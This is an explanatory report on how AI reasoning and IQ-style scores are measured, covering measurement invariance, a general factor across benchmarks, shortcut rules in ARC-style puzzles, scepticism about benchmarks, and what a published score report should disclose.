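*Position* (2025), a paper which argues that AI needs tests of its own, sets out how to check for invariance. Researchers describe each item by an equation:

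result on the item = *a* + *b* × ability + chance error

The value *a* measures how easy the item is, and *b* how strongly success depends on the ability. Researchers estimate both from a sample of people and again from a sample of models. If the two sets of estimates differ by more than chance would explain, equal scores don't indicate equal ability. In a weaker form of invariance, only the *b* values agree. Researchers can then study how the ability relates to other things within each group, but they still can't put a model on the human scale.

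Most attempts to check this have used personality tests. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023) notes that researchers examine invariance thoroughly when they move a test from one group of people to another, and questions whether the validity of such tests carries over to models. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) summarises an experiment in which three models filled in a standard personality questionnaire. The models tended to agree with both a statement and its opposite, and their answers did not fall into the five personality traits the questionnaire measures in people. In another experiment, translating the items changed scores by 5% to 20%.

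A reasoning test is less open to the first of these faults, because a model can't earn points by agreeing with everything. These results therefore show that invariance can fail badly, but not that it fails on matrix puzzles. Testing that would require giving the same puzzles to many people and many models and comparing which ones are hardest for each group.

Such a study would also have to decide what counts as one test-taker. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025), which examined tests of sexism, racism and morality, notes that researchers disagree about whether a model resembles an individual or a whole population. Seven runs of one model could therefore count as one test-taker sitting the test seven times or as seven test-takers sitting it once each.

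### Why IQ predicts other abilities in people

IQ tests matter because their results correlate with results on other mental tests and with outcomes in life. In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Krakauer (2026) explains in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that researchers have since found the same pattern across many populations and sets of tests. A single general factor, known as *g*, typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the differences in people's results. It also predicts performance at work, educational attainment and health.

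Psychologists still disagree about why results on different tests correlate. Some believe that *g* reflects a real capacity, such as the speed or efficiency of the brain. Others think every test draws on many small abilities, and results correlate because the tests share some of them. An employer who uses a test to predict job performance doesn't need to know who is right, because scores have been found to correlate with performance in people like the applicants.

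The correlation between people's IQ scores and how well they do other work is not evidence that the same is true of language models, which learned their skills in a different way. To use IQ scores in the same way for models, researchers would have to give an IQ test to many models, measure how well those models do other work, and show that the test scores predict it. The prediction should also hold for models released after the study.

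### A general factor in AI benchmarks

Several studies have found something like *g* in models' benchmark scores:

| Study | Models | Benchmarks | Share of differences due to one factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |

Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, concluded that a combined score based on this factor is highly reliable. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) instead concludes from its 75% that many benchmarks measure much the same thing, so researchers need more varied ones. The pattern was weaker in an early study of 29 models, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023). *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*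 (2026) gives that study's average correlation between tasks as 0.56, compared with 0.73 for Ilić and Gignac.

These shares are higher than the 40% to 60% in people, but this doesn't mean models have a more unified intelligence. New models are better than old ones at nearly everything, which is enough to produce a strong general factor. Similarly, vocabulary and shoe size would correlate in a group of children aged five to fifteen, because both increase with age. When Krakauer removed the effect of release dates, the share fell from 90% to 77%. The remaining correlation could come partly from similar training data, or from developers all working to improve scores on the same benchmarks.

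The factor may also be weakening. Krakauer divided models into periods and analysed four benchmarks in each:

| Release period | Models | Share due to one factor |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 64% |

The last period begins with the first reasoning models. Krakauer suggests that a second factor appeared with them, separating long reasoning from broad recall, but with only four models this is a guess. Among four models, one factor would account for at least a third of the differences in scores whatever the scores were, and would often account for more than half even if the scores were random.

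All of these studies used AI benchmarks rather than IQ tests normed on people, so they can't show that a score on the Mensa Norway puzzles measures the general factor in models.

### IQ as a rough summary

The general factor is still the best argument for giving models a single number. If one factor accounts for two thirds or more of the differences between models, a model that ranks high on one broad test will usually rank high on others. Readers can therefore use TrackingAI's unpublished test to see roughly how a new model compares with last year's, as long as all the models answered the same questions in the same format.

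Ranking models doesn't require the human scale. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into its Capabilities Index, whose values look like IQs but aren't. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports values of 166 for GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

A high place on the index doesn't guarantee that a model can do a particular job. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard the organisation expects of an employee. The index might still predict which of the six would do best, but an employer would also need to know what level is good enough.

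A single number can also lead someone to choose the wrong model for a given purpose. Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by two points on the overall index but trailed it by three on software engineering, 164 to 167.

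## Does a high score show that the model reasons abstractly?

Construct validity is how well a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. A maths test in difficult English, for example, has poor construct validity because it partly measures reading.

A headline that gives Model X 85% for abstract reasoning combines the claim that the model got 85% of the test items right with the claim that it did so through a general ability, which should also help it with unfamiliar problems outside the test. The first claim can be true without the second. Suppose that in every example of a grid puzzle, the largest shape stays and the others vanish, and the largest shape happens to be red each time. One solver keeps the largest shape and another keeps the red one. If the largest shape in the test grid is also red, both answer correctly, but only the first would solve a grid whose largest shape was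 blue.

Many benchmarks provide little evidence for the second claim. For *Measuring What Matters* (2025), Andrew Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Many had vague or contested definitions of the ability they tested, and only 16% used statistical tests to compare models. About 27% included items chosen for convenience, such as questions from an existing exam. Exams that forbid calculators use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a high score on such items doesn't show that a model can handle harder numbers.

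### GPT-3 against university students

A dispute over analogies shows how hard the second claim is to settle. In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), Webb, Holyoak and Lu compared GPT-3 with students at the University of California, Los Angeles. They wrote a new test, the digit matrices, so that GPT-3 could not have seen the problems in training. It follows the format of Raven's matrices but uses numbers instead of figures. For example, if the rows are "4 5 6", "2 3 4" and "7 8 _", the answer is 9.

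They also used letter strings. If *a b c d* changes to *a b c e*, what should *i j k l* change to? Most people answer *i j k m*, because the last letter moves one step along the alphabet. Harder versions add complications, such as doubled letters or a reversed order.

GPT-3 did better than the average student on both tests. Its odds of a right answer were 1.88 times those of the 40 students on the matrices and 1.76 times those of the 57 students on the letter strings. At 1.88 times the odds, GPT-3 would get about 65% right on problems where students got 50%. But the best student solved every matrix, and students clearly beat GPT-3 at recognising which of two stories had the same causal structure as a third.

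GPT-3 also tended to do worse on the same kinds of problem as the students, with a correlation of 0.39 on the matrices and 0.70 on the letter strings. Webb and colleagues concluded that the model had acquired a general ability to solve new analogies without training on them.

The new problems rule out memorised answers, but they still contain familiar material. The alphabet appears in its usual order all over the internet, and the blank in a digit matrix was always in the last position.

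### Altered alphabets and moved blanks

Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, objected that these methods could not establish a general ability, and found that GPT-3 did much worse with a shuffled alphabet. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) explains the logic of such tests, which is similar to that of the altered maths problems used to check for contamination. In ordinary arithmetic, 15 + 14 is 29, but in base 9, which uses only the digits 0 to 8, it is 30. Someone with a general method for addition should do about as well in base 9, while someone who relies on familiar sums will do worse. GPT-4 and other models of the time usually scored above chance on altered tasks, but the results suggested that they relied partly on habits specific to the usual version.

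In *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Lewis and Mitchell (2024) repeated the comparison on a larger scale. They gave 263 online participants 14 letter-string problems each. Some problems used an alphabet with 2 to 20 letters out of order, and others used an alphabet of symbols. If *b* and *u* trade places, for example, *t* is followed by *b* and then *v*, so *r s t b* should change to *r s t v*. People and models saw the altered alphabet next to each problem.

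Another 301 people solved ten digit matrices each. In one variant, the blank could be in any of the nine positions. In another, symbols replaced the digits.

| Problems | People | GPT-3 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple letter strings, all alphabets | 75.4% | 48.8% | 45.2% |
| Letter strings with one complication, all alphabets | 35.8% | 33.3% (without symbol alphabets) | 27.1% |
| Digit matrices, blank in the last position | 71.5% | – | 81.0% |
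| Digit matrices, blank in a random position | 77.1% | – | 47.7% |
| Matrices with symbols | 70.4% | – | 79.2% |

GPT-4's score fell 33 points when the blank was moved, although the rules of the matrices stayed the same. People scored slightly higher than before. GPT-4 could parse the format, since it correctly located the blank in all nine positions when asked. One possible explanation for the drop is that a blank at the end only requires the model to continue the text, which is what language models are trained to do.

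Using symbols made almost no difference to GPT-4's performance, so it had learned something more general than patterns of digits. People also did badly on the letter strings with complications, and the gap between people and models was much smaller there. The results therefore show that GPT-4 had some ability, but that it was less robust than people's.

### Did the altered problems test counting?

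In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied to the early criticism of the letter strings. They argued that a shuffled alphabet also tests counting, because the solver has to work out where each letter stands in an unfamiliar list. Language models were known to count badly, so a model could understand the analogy and still give the wrong letter.

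To test this, they used a version of GPT-4 that could write and run programs. It got 60 problems in which letters moved one step along a shuffled alphabet and 60 in which letters moved two steps. Another 99 people tried six one-step problems each, and 97 people tried six two-step problems each. GPT-4 often wrote code to look up the letters' positions without being told to. It solved 40 of the 60 one-step problems and 30 of the 60 two-step ones. These results did not differ significantly from people's. GPT-4 without code did significantly worse than people.

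The two versions of GPT-4 differed in more than their ability to count. The prompt for plain GPT-4 asked for only the answer, while the version with code usually reasoned in writing before it answered, which may explain some of the improvement. Either way, the test conditions partly caused the low scores on shuffled alphabets.

Some of the answers marked wrong also follow a rule that fits the problem, so it is unclear whether they should count as errors. In one problem, *x k l y w* changes to *x y l k w*. The intended rule is to sort the letters into the order of the shuffled alphabet, but swapping the second and fourth letters fits equally well. Of the 50 errors GPT-4 made with code, 23 (46%) followed a valid alternative rule, compared with 39% of the errors in the human data from Lewis and Mitchell.

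Lewis and Mitchell reject the counting argument. They say that to continue a sequence, a solver only has to know which letter comes next, not that *b* is the sixth letter and *p* the twenty-first. Converting letters to numbers turns the puzzle into arithmetic, which the inventors of letter-string puzzles wanted to avoid. The counting argument also can't explain the drop on the digit matrices, because moving the blank doesn't require the solver to find positions in an unfamiliar alphabet.

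These scores are out of date, because neither side tested a reasoning model and current models routinely reason at length before they answer. The dispute still matters because it shows how altering a test can add a difficulty that the researchers did not intend to study.

### The rules behind the answers

Asking solvers to explain their answers is another way to find out whether they used the intended idea. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) did this with ConceptARC, a set of 480 grid puzzles about 16 simple concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "above and below". They asked OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for both the answer grid and the rule behind it, then judged whether each rule was the intended one, an unintended one that also fitted the examples, or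 wrong.

In one puzzle, the intended rule was to pick the colour in the middle. Claude's rule was to find the least common colours, sort them by code number and return the second smallest. This fitted the examples and produced the right answer, but it did not depend on which colour was in the middle.

The table gives the results at medium reasoning effort, with models allowed to run code. For puzzles given as numbers, the share of intended rules is calculated from the paper's separate figures for right and wrong grids.

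| Model | Form of the puzzle | Right grid | Intended rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | Numbers | 75.6% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Numbers | 60.4% | 46% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Numbers | 55.0% | 57% |
| o3 | Pictures | 29.2% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Pictures | 5.8% | 23.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Pictures | 6.9% | 14.4% |

When the grids were given as numbers, about 27% of o3's correct answers came with an unintended or wrong rule, so its accuracy overstates how often it found the intended one. o3's accuracy was 20 points higher than Claude's, but the two models stated the intended rule equally often. Claude lost many points on puzzles where it found the intended rule but produced the wrong grid. A few of those losses were only formatting errors, and accepting other formats would have raised its accuracy from 55.0% to 59.2%.

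When the puzzles are shown as pictures, accuracy understates how often the models work out the rule. o3 stated the intended rule on 40% of the puzzles but produced the right grid for only about half of those. Many of its answers showed signs that it had misread the picture, such as a grid of the wrong size.

People saw the puzzles as pictures and got 73% of the grids right. They gave an unintended or wrong rule for only about 7% of those correct grids. The team could not classify the rules for another 19%, because people wrote something unclear or nothing useful. If all of these rules were unintended or wrong, which is unlikely, the human share would be 26%, about the same as o3's. People might also have used more shortcuts if they had seen rows of numbers, as the models did.

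A stated rule is an imperfect record of how a model found its answer. The grids matched the stated rules in over 90% of cases, which suggests that the models usually didn't make up the rules afterward. But when the team ran 48 of the puzzles three times each, the rule stayed in the same category for only about 55% of them. The overall percentages are therefore more reliable than the explanation of any single answer.

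An unintended rule becomes a problem when someone relies on the score to predict how the model will do elsewhere. For a puzzle about overlapping shapes, Claude identified the bottom shape as the colour that filled the smallest share of the rectangle around it. This rule would have worked on every test grid for that puzzle, but it would fail if the bottom shape were a solid block. The right answers are therefore weak evidence that Claude understood that one shape was underneath another.

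### Newer models and repeated use of a rule

Later studies check whether a model can use the same rule more than once. *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) adds five tasks to each of the 400 public training puzzles of ARC-AGI-1. The model must write a program for the rule, judge whether five new examples follow it, invent an example, repair a faulty one, and work backwards from an output grid to a possible input.

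GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 84% to 89% of the ordinary puzzles. When these three models and two open models had to get all five additional tasks right, their scores fell to between 21% and 58%. On 50 new puzzles the team wrote for the study, the five models passed all five tasks only 1% to 8% of the time.

Part of this drop comes from requiring a model to pass all five tasks. A model with an independent 90% chance of passing each task would pass all five on only 59% of the puzzles. The models also mostly ran at low reasoning effort, and each task was a separate conversation in which they had to work out the rule again. The study has no results from ordinary people on the five tasks, so we don't know how many would pass. Models often contradicted a rule for which they had written a correct program, which is more telling than the drop itself.

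In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) kept the ordinary task but gave models ten test grids per puzzle. Their set has 1,600 new puzzles on the same 16 concepts. The best open model they tested, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63.5% of the grids. It solved at least one grid in 93% of the puzzles, but all ten in only 23%.

If the model had either mastered a rule or not understood it at all, it would have solved all ten grids in about 63% of the puzzles. If it had a 63.5% chance of solving each grid, independent of the others, it would have solved all ten in about 1%. The actual figure lies between the two, so the model seems to have mastered some rules and applied others unreliably. A score from one test grid per puzzle can't distinguish mastery from unreliable application.

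The same team looked for signs of abstraction inside the model. They recorded its internal state after it had read the examples for a puzzle, then compared these states across puzzles. For example, two puzzles might both recolour objects while a third moves them. In one of the model's middle layers, the states for the two puzzles that shared an operation were closer together 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The figure was still 72% when the researchers compared only puzzles that looked similar. The model therefore represents operations such as recolouring, not just how the grids look. Mondorf and colleagues have not shown that it uses this information to solve the puzzles.

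None of the models in these two studies is among the strongest of late 2026. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are better evidence about current models, because the games were unpublished and each had its own rules and goal. ARC Prize found that Astra's notes described the objects in a game, how they affected one another, and which actions to take in which order. The notes look much more like a working model of the game than like the colour-code shortcuts in the ConceptARC study. ARC Prize regards the result as meaningful progress towards generalisation, but not as proof of human-level general intelligence. In these games, the same action in the same situation always has the same effect, and there is a fixed goal to find. Many problems outside the games have neither feature.

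### The sceptical argument

Some researchers doubt that benchmark scores can support any claim about general ability. In *Line Goes Up?*, Fodor (2025) argues that developers design and train their models to do well on popular benchmarks, so scores rise faster than the ability behind them. Benchmark makers rarely check whether a high score predicts success at other work. Chess programs showed long ago that a machine can do a task without the intelligence a person needs for it, but benchmark makers often assume otherwise. IQ tests raise the same problem of measurement invariance, since a test may not measure the same thing in different groups.

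As evidence, Fodor points to the science questions in GPQA. On the hardest ones, experts did four times as well as non-experts, but on the easier ones only twice as well. Language models scored about the same on both groups, which suggests that they answered in a different way from people. Fodor also doubts that FrontierMath tests insight in models, because it marks only the final answer, which a model might reach through complex but superficial shortcuts.

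Deveci and Ataman (2025) collected the results that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had published on 52 benchmarks in *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking*. Models from at least one of the companies had reached 80% on 27 of the benchmarks, and 15 of the other 25 had only come out in 2025. Scores often fall again when a harder benchmark replaces an old one. Deveci and Ataman take this as a sign that models may have mastered the old tests more than reasoning itself.

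That conclusion doesn't follow from the drop alone, because people also score lower on harder tests. Deveci and Ataman also found some evidence for the opposite view. Models that improved on one benchmark generally improved on others of the same type, as one would expect if they had gained a skill that carries over.

### Open problems in mathematics as outside evidence

Open problems can test the sceptical argument because they have no answer key that a model could have memorised. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The Decoder reported that nine outside mathematicians had verified the proof. By July, a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable had shown that the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim in algebra, is false in three or more dimensions. Terence Tao (2026)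 noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* that the counterexample was very quick to verify but highly unlikely to be found by brute force.

In October, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely computers can approximate the answers to certain hard problems. According to Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction.

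These results answer some of the objections. Fodor's point about final answers doesn't apply to a proof, because mathematicians or a computer can check every step. Contamination can't explain the results either, although the models had certainly read a great deal of related mathematics. Some AI systems can therefore produce long, valid and original arguments, and sceptics can no longer attribute high scores in mathematics only to memory and superficial shortcuts.

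It is harder to say how often they can do this, because news about open problems mostly covers successes, while a benchmark also reports failures. If a model tried 500 open problems and solved five, its success rate would be 1%, but it would still make headlines five times. The number of attempts matters here, as it does for pass@k.

The results also don't show how well models handle unfamiliar puzzles. Someone could be excellent at mathematics and mediocre at ARC puzzles, or the reverse. A mathematician, human or artificial, can draw on a large literature of definitions, methods and partial results, while someone solving an ARC puzzle has to find the rule from a few examples.

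GPT-5.6 Sol had already solved open problems in mathematics when it scored 7.8% on the semi-private games of ARC-AGI-3. Even with OpenAI's improved harness, it reached only 38.3% on the public games. Its success in mathematics was a good reason to suspect a fault in the test set-up, but nobody could have used that success to predict the score after the fault was fixed.

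## What should a report of a reasoning score contain?

OpenAI staff found out why GPT-5.6 Sol had done so badly on ARC-AGI-3 by reading its attempts and changing the harness. Readers of a press release can do neither, so they depend on the details that the tester publishes. The cases so far suggest ten fields for a standard report. A press release needs the second column of this table, and a technical report should add the third:

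| Field | Minimum for a press release | Added in a technical report | Misreading it prevents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Exact version and test date | Company that ran the model, and differences from the version on sale | Customers expect a preview's score from the product they can buy |
| Prompt and harness | Name and maker of the harness, with the tools and memory it provides | Full prompt, code, length limits and treatment of errors | Readers credit the model with a gain that came from the software |
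| Effort, attempts and cost | Effort setting, attempts per item and total cost | Tokens per item, and the method of choosing among attempts | Readers expect everyday use to match a run that cost $456,000 |
| Items | Benchmark, version, number of items, and whether they are public | Exact subset, a sample item and any items left out | Readers compare scores from different questions |
| Marking rule | What counts as a success | Partial credit, judge models and known errors in the answer key | Readers take an efficiency score for the share of tasks solved |
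| Runs and chance error | Number of runs and a 95% interval | Results for each item and run | Readers take a lead of one or two puzzles for a real difference |
| Earlier exposure | Whether the developer trained the model on the benchmark's public items | Contamination checks, and scores on both public and private items | Readers take practice for general ability |
| People | Who they were, how many, and what share scored below the model | Recruitment, pay, time, number of tries and full distribution | Readers take a small or unusual group for "most people" |
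| Tester and funding | Who ran the test and who paid | Who had access to the items, and any conflicts of interest | Readers take a developer's own result for an independent one |
| Missing results | Whether the score is the best of several | Every completed run, with reasons for leaving any out | Readers take the best result for the typical one |

The most important field depends on the claim. If a developer announces that a new model beats an old one, readers first need to know whether both ran in the same harness on the same items. If the claim compares a model with "most people", it matters more which people were tested and how their scores were distributed.

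A report should name the model and benchmark more exactly than is usual. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that gathers published scores in a common format. One of its examples is the claim that GPT-5 scores 99.4% on MATH, a set of competition problems. The figure comes from one part of MATH-500, a smaller selection from that set, so comparing it with a score for the whole of MATH would mean comparing results on different problems.

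The choice of answer format can hide progress. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, describe how OpenAI tested o3 on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks how to fix problems in laboratory work. OpenAI had the model pick one option per question, and o3 scored 59%, the same as the older o1. SecureBio, which made the test, recommends a harder format in which the model must find all the correct options. In that format, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI named the format it used, and SecureBio published its recommendation later, but readers of OpenAI's report could not have known that the easier format might be hiding a nine-point improvement.

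### Existing standards

Several published standards cover parts of this list. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, written with advice from 23 experts, covers tests of dangerous chemical and biological abilities. Wei and colleagues (2025) wrote a checklist for human baselines. In the United States, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* presents a draft guide, AI 800-2, and the NAAIMES guide builds on that draft. The EU has a code of practice for developers of general-purpose AI, and ARC Prize has a policy for its own tests.

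| Standard | Is it binding? | Main gap for a reasoning score |
|---|---|---|
| *STREAM (ChemBio)* | No | No separate criterion for contamination or for who paid |
| Wei and colleagues' checklist | No | Covers only the human baseline |
| AI 800-2 (draft) | No | Treats repeated runs mainly as a question of cost and precision |
| NAAIMES guide | No | Leaves out the interpretation of results and most questions specific to agents |
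| EU code of practice | Companies choose whether to sign, but the AI Act behind it is law | Concerns safety tests, not scores in advertising |
| ARC Prize policy | Only for ARC Prize and the developers it has agreements with | Requires neither repeated runs nor a standard error |

STREAM asks developers to report details of the people in a human baseline, how they scored, how their test differed from the model's, and how the testers got them to do their best. A developer with no human baseline should explain why and offer another comparison. These recommendations apply just as well to reasoning tests. The standard covers only the quality of reporting, so a developer could meet it with a badly designed test by describing the design fully.

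NIST released the draft of AI 800-2 in January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. It doesn't seem to have issued a final version. The NAAIMES guide still linked to the draft in July, and the December news list from NIST's AI centre includes newer documents but no final AI 800-2.

According to *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), by researchers at Princeton University, the draft advises testers to analyse uncertainty, consider publishing results for each item as well as totals, and qualify their claims. The draft also lists releasing transcripts, the full records of what a model wrote and did, as an emerging practice.

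The Princeton group wants the final version to put more weight on reliability. It tested 14 models in more than 500 benchmark runs and found that models released between early 2024 and late 2025 became steadily more accurate but only slightly more reliable. Rewording a request without changing its meaning could still make an agent fail. The group recommends running each task about five times and reporting how much its results varied. Users can plan around a model's failures only if it fails the same tasks each time rather than different ones, and these reports would show whether it does.

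The EU code comes closest to a legal duty. According to NAAIMES, an appendix to the code's safety chapter requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity (the test supports its conclusion), external validity (the result carries over to real conditions) and reproducibility (other testers can repeat the test). A developer could meet these requirements in its safety tests and still advertise a reasoning score without naming the harness.

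ARC Prize's policy covers most of the ten fields, at least for its own tests. For each model, ARC Prize writes a configuration file with the model's name, effort levels and token limits, and it runs the test with open-source code. It calculates costs from list prices. It promises to say when it leaves out an effort level and why. Time-outs are a common reason, especially at high effort. But the policy doesn't require developers to disclose whether they trained on the public items, which left readers unsure about the o3 preview.

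ARC Prize checks for leaks by comparing scores on public and semi-private items, and treats a shrinking gap as a warning sign. This makes sense for ARC-AGI-1, where the public puzzles are easier and a leak of the semi-private ones would bring the two scores together. On ARC-AGI-3, the public games are harder, so a leak would widen the gap and go undetected under the same rule.

### What developers leave out

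Reed and colleagues checked three safety reports from 2025 against STREAM to see how much developers disclose. The reports covered OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two analysts usually graded each test independently, then the group settled disagreements and asked the companies for comments.

Of the 23 criteria in the overall count, 16 were met in full or in part by at least one report for at least one test. No report met the other seven. Each report met far fewer criteria for any single test. The Claude report met at most 11 of 23, and the Gemini report at most 5 of 19. OpenAI's report met 11 of 20 for one test and 8 of 22 for another.

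None of the three reports included a sample question or full details of how the testers prompted and equipped the model. Anthropic, for example, reported results on 33 private questions about biological weapons. Without a sample, readers can't tell whether the questions tested factual knowledge or the ability to plan, which are very different.

The companies also left out different information. For the virology test, Google gave confidence intervals but no human scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic did the reverse. When Reed and colleagues added published expert scores to Google's chart, Gemini scored higher than the experts on three of the six tests and about the same on the others. That comparison needs a note that the experts had taken the harder version of the virology test.

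All three analysts had helped to write STREAM, and some of the grading required judgement, so other people might have counted slightly differently. The sample probably makes the industry's reporting look better than it was, since the group chose some of the most detailed reports of their time. The reports also came out before STREAM did.

A newer and much larger audit found even wider gaps. Reuel and colleagues collected about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models and checked whether each came with the basic settings needed to repeat the test. For ordinary tests, these were the temperature and the maximum length of the reply. Of the 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and measure, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting. For tests of agents, the plan and the limits on the run were missing every time.

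In 180 cases where both a developer and an outside tester had reported a model's score on the same benchmark, the outside testers disclosed 16.6% of the basic settings on average and the developers disclosed none. Such cases are rare, because 98.2% of model and benchmark combinations had results from only one party. In 94 of the 181 cases where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than 5%.

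The 5% limit ignores chance, which can easily produce a gap of that size on a small test. The database also draws on leaderboards and automatic converters, so it may miss settings that a developer described in a long document elsewhere. The 96.5% therefore measures how often scores circulate without their settings, not how often developers keep them secret. In either case, someone who finds the score on a leaderboard doesn't see the settings.

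Academic researchers face stricter rules, because major conferences require a checklist with each paper. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) reviewed 257 papers from 1981 to 2024 and sorted their criticisms of testing methods into 22 concerns. It then looked for these concerns in the checklists of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the main society for research on language technology, and NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The ACL checklist addressed 8 of the concerns and the NeurIPS checklist addressed 6. Neither checklist had a specific item for the remaining 14.

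The missing concerns include whether a test measures the ability it is meant to, whether its answer key is right, and how leaderboards distort comparisons. Only the ACL checklist touched on contamination. Dhar and colleagues counted a concern as covered even if an item addressed only part of it, so the totals of 8 and 6 are generous. But both checklists ask authors to discuss limitations in general, and a careful author could raise any of the 14 concerns there.

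Outside tests don't guarantee better reporting either. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that developers' reports often mention outside testers only in general terms, with little about their methods, and that, according to some analyses, the quality of reporting has declined.

### Private items, secret software and long reports

Publishing some details would damage a test. The log of a model's attempt at a puzzle usually contains the puzzle, so releasing the logs of a private test would make its items public. A tester can publish most of the ten fields, including the number of items, the marking rule and the human conditions, without revealing any puzzles.

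ARC Prize publishes logs only for its public puzzles, including the models' answers and the time, cost and score on each puzzle, so readers can study a model's mistakes while the semi-private puzzles stay hidden. Testers of private benchmarks can also publish one sample item, as Reed and colleagues recommend, and black out anything dangerous. Dropping the published puzzle from a set of 120 would change the score by less than a percentage point. If even one sample is too sensitive, STREAM suggests that developers show the details to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and include its statement in the report.

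A developer may regard its harness as a trade secret, but readers can interpret a score without the source code if they know what the harness gives the model, such as its earlier reasoning, a summary of old messages or the ability to run code. OpenAI needed only a few sentences to describe the two settings that had lowered Sol's score. A developer that won't disclose this can add a score from a public harness, so readers have at least one result with a known method.

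Length is a harder problem, because many people won't read a long report and developers are often in a hurry to release their models. Reuel and colleagues observe that earlier schemes, which relied on people to fill in forms, were never widely adopted. Their system therefore takes most of its information from existing databases. It shows technical readers which settings are missing and gives other readers a sentence such as "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." The policy specialists they interviewed wanted this kind of plain summary because they had little time to work through technical details.

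Finally, one fixed method can underrate some models, as the Standard harness probably did with Sol. NAAIMES separates the marking from the rest of the test. Testers should mark every model's answers in the same way, but they may adapt prompts and settings to each model if they want to find out what it can do. They should then record what they changed, why, and how it affected the results.

Publishing results under two labelled conditions lets readers compare models under the same rules and see how each performs with its own features. ARC Prize does this with its two harnesses, which it says answer different questions. But the second condition can be expensive. Adding the Standard harness for Astra at high effort raised the total cost from $18,817 to $59,522. Publishing both scores also doesn't stop a developer or journalist from quoting only the higher one, as happened with Astra, or from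 comparing it with another model's lower one.

### Independent testing

An outside tester has less reason than a developer to choose flattering settings. When ARC Prize launched its Verified programme, it explained that scores from other sources are often based on different puzzles and prompts, which makes them hard to compare. It counts a score as verified only if it ran the test itself on hidden items. Developers may show the programme's badge only next to verified scores.

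A panel of academics reviews the testing method, though not each result. One member, Melanie Mitchell, co-wrote the study that used altered alphabets. The foundation must publish its results for a new model within 30 days of release, and sponsors can't delay them.

The arrangement still involves a conflict of interest. ARC Prize announced the programme together with donations from five AI labs to fund work on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize says that donors have no influence on the tests and no access to hidden items, and that staff with a personal interest in a lab take no part in decisions about it. It also publishes its donors' names. These rules make improper influence less likely and easier to notice, but the foundation depends partly on money from companies whose models it may test.

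Many developers can't get a verified score. ARC Prize generally tests commercial models only if the company earns more than $10 million a month from them, on the theory that a large business has good reasons not to tune its models to one benchmark. Smaller developers can post results on a community leaderboard, but ARC Prize checks only a few exceptional ones.

The US government has also begun to offer independent tests. In July, Kelley (2026) reported in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* on a programme that grades models on data reserved for the purpose. It will start with models that handle both images and text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. Unseen data reduces the risk of contamination, but readers of those scores will still need the other fields.

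### The form filled in for GPT-6 Astra

Astra's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 is one of the better documented scores. The table shows what ARC Prize's results and policy provide, and which questions remain:

| Field | Public information | Open question |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-6 Astra, tested in September 2026 | How would the version in ChatGPT score? |
| Prompt and harness | Provider Adapter harness, run with open-source test code | How much did each of its two memory features contribute? |
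| Effort, attempts and cost | High effort, one run, $18,817 | – |
| Items | 55 semi-private games | What do the hidden games look like? |
| Marking rule | RHAE, with the human baseline as revised in April 2026 | – |
| Runs and chance error | One run | How much would the score vary in further runs? |
| Earlier exposure | Unpublished games, and an agreement that the developer keeps no data | Did the training data include similar games? |
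| People | Median number of actions among those who completed each level, with details of pay and time | What share of people finished the semi-private games? |
| Tester and funding | ARC Prize, which lists its donors | Who paid for this run? |
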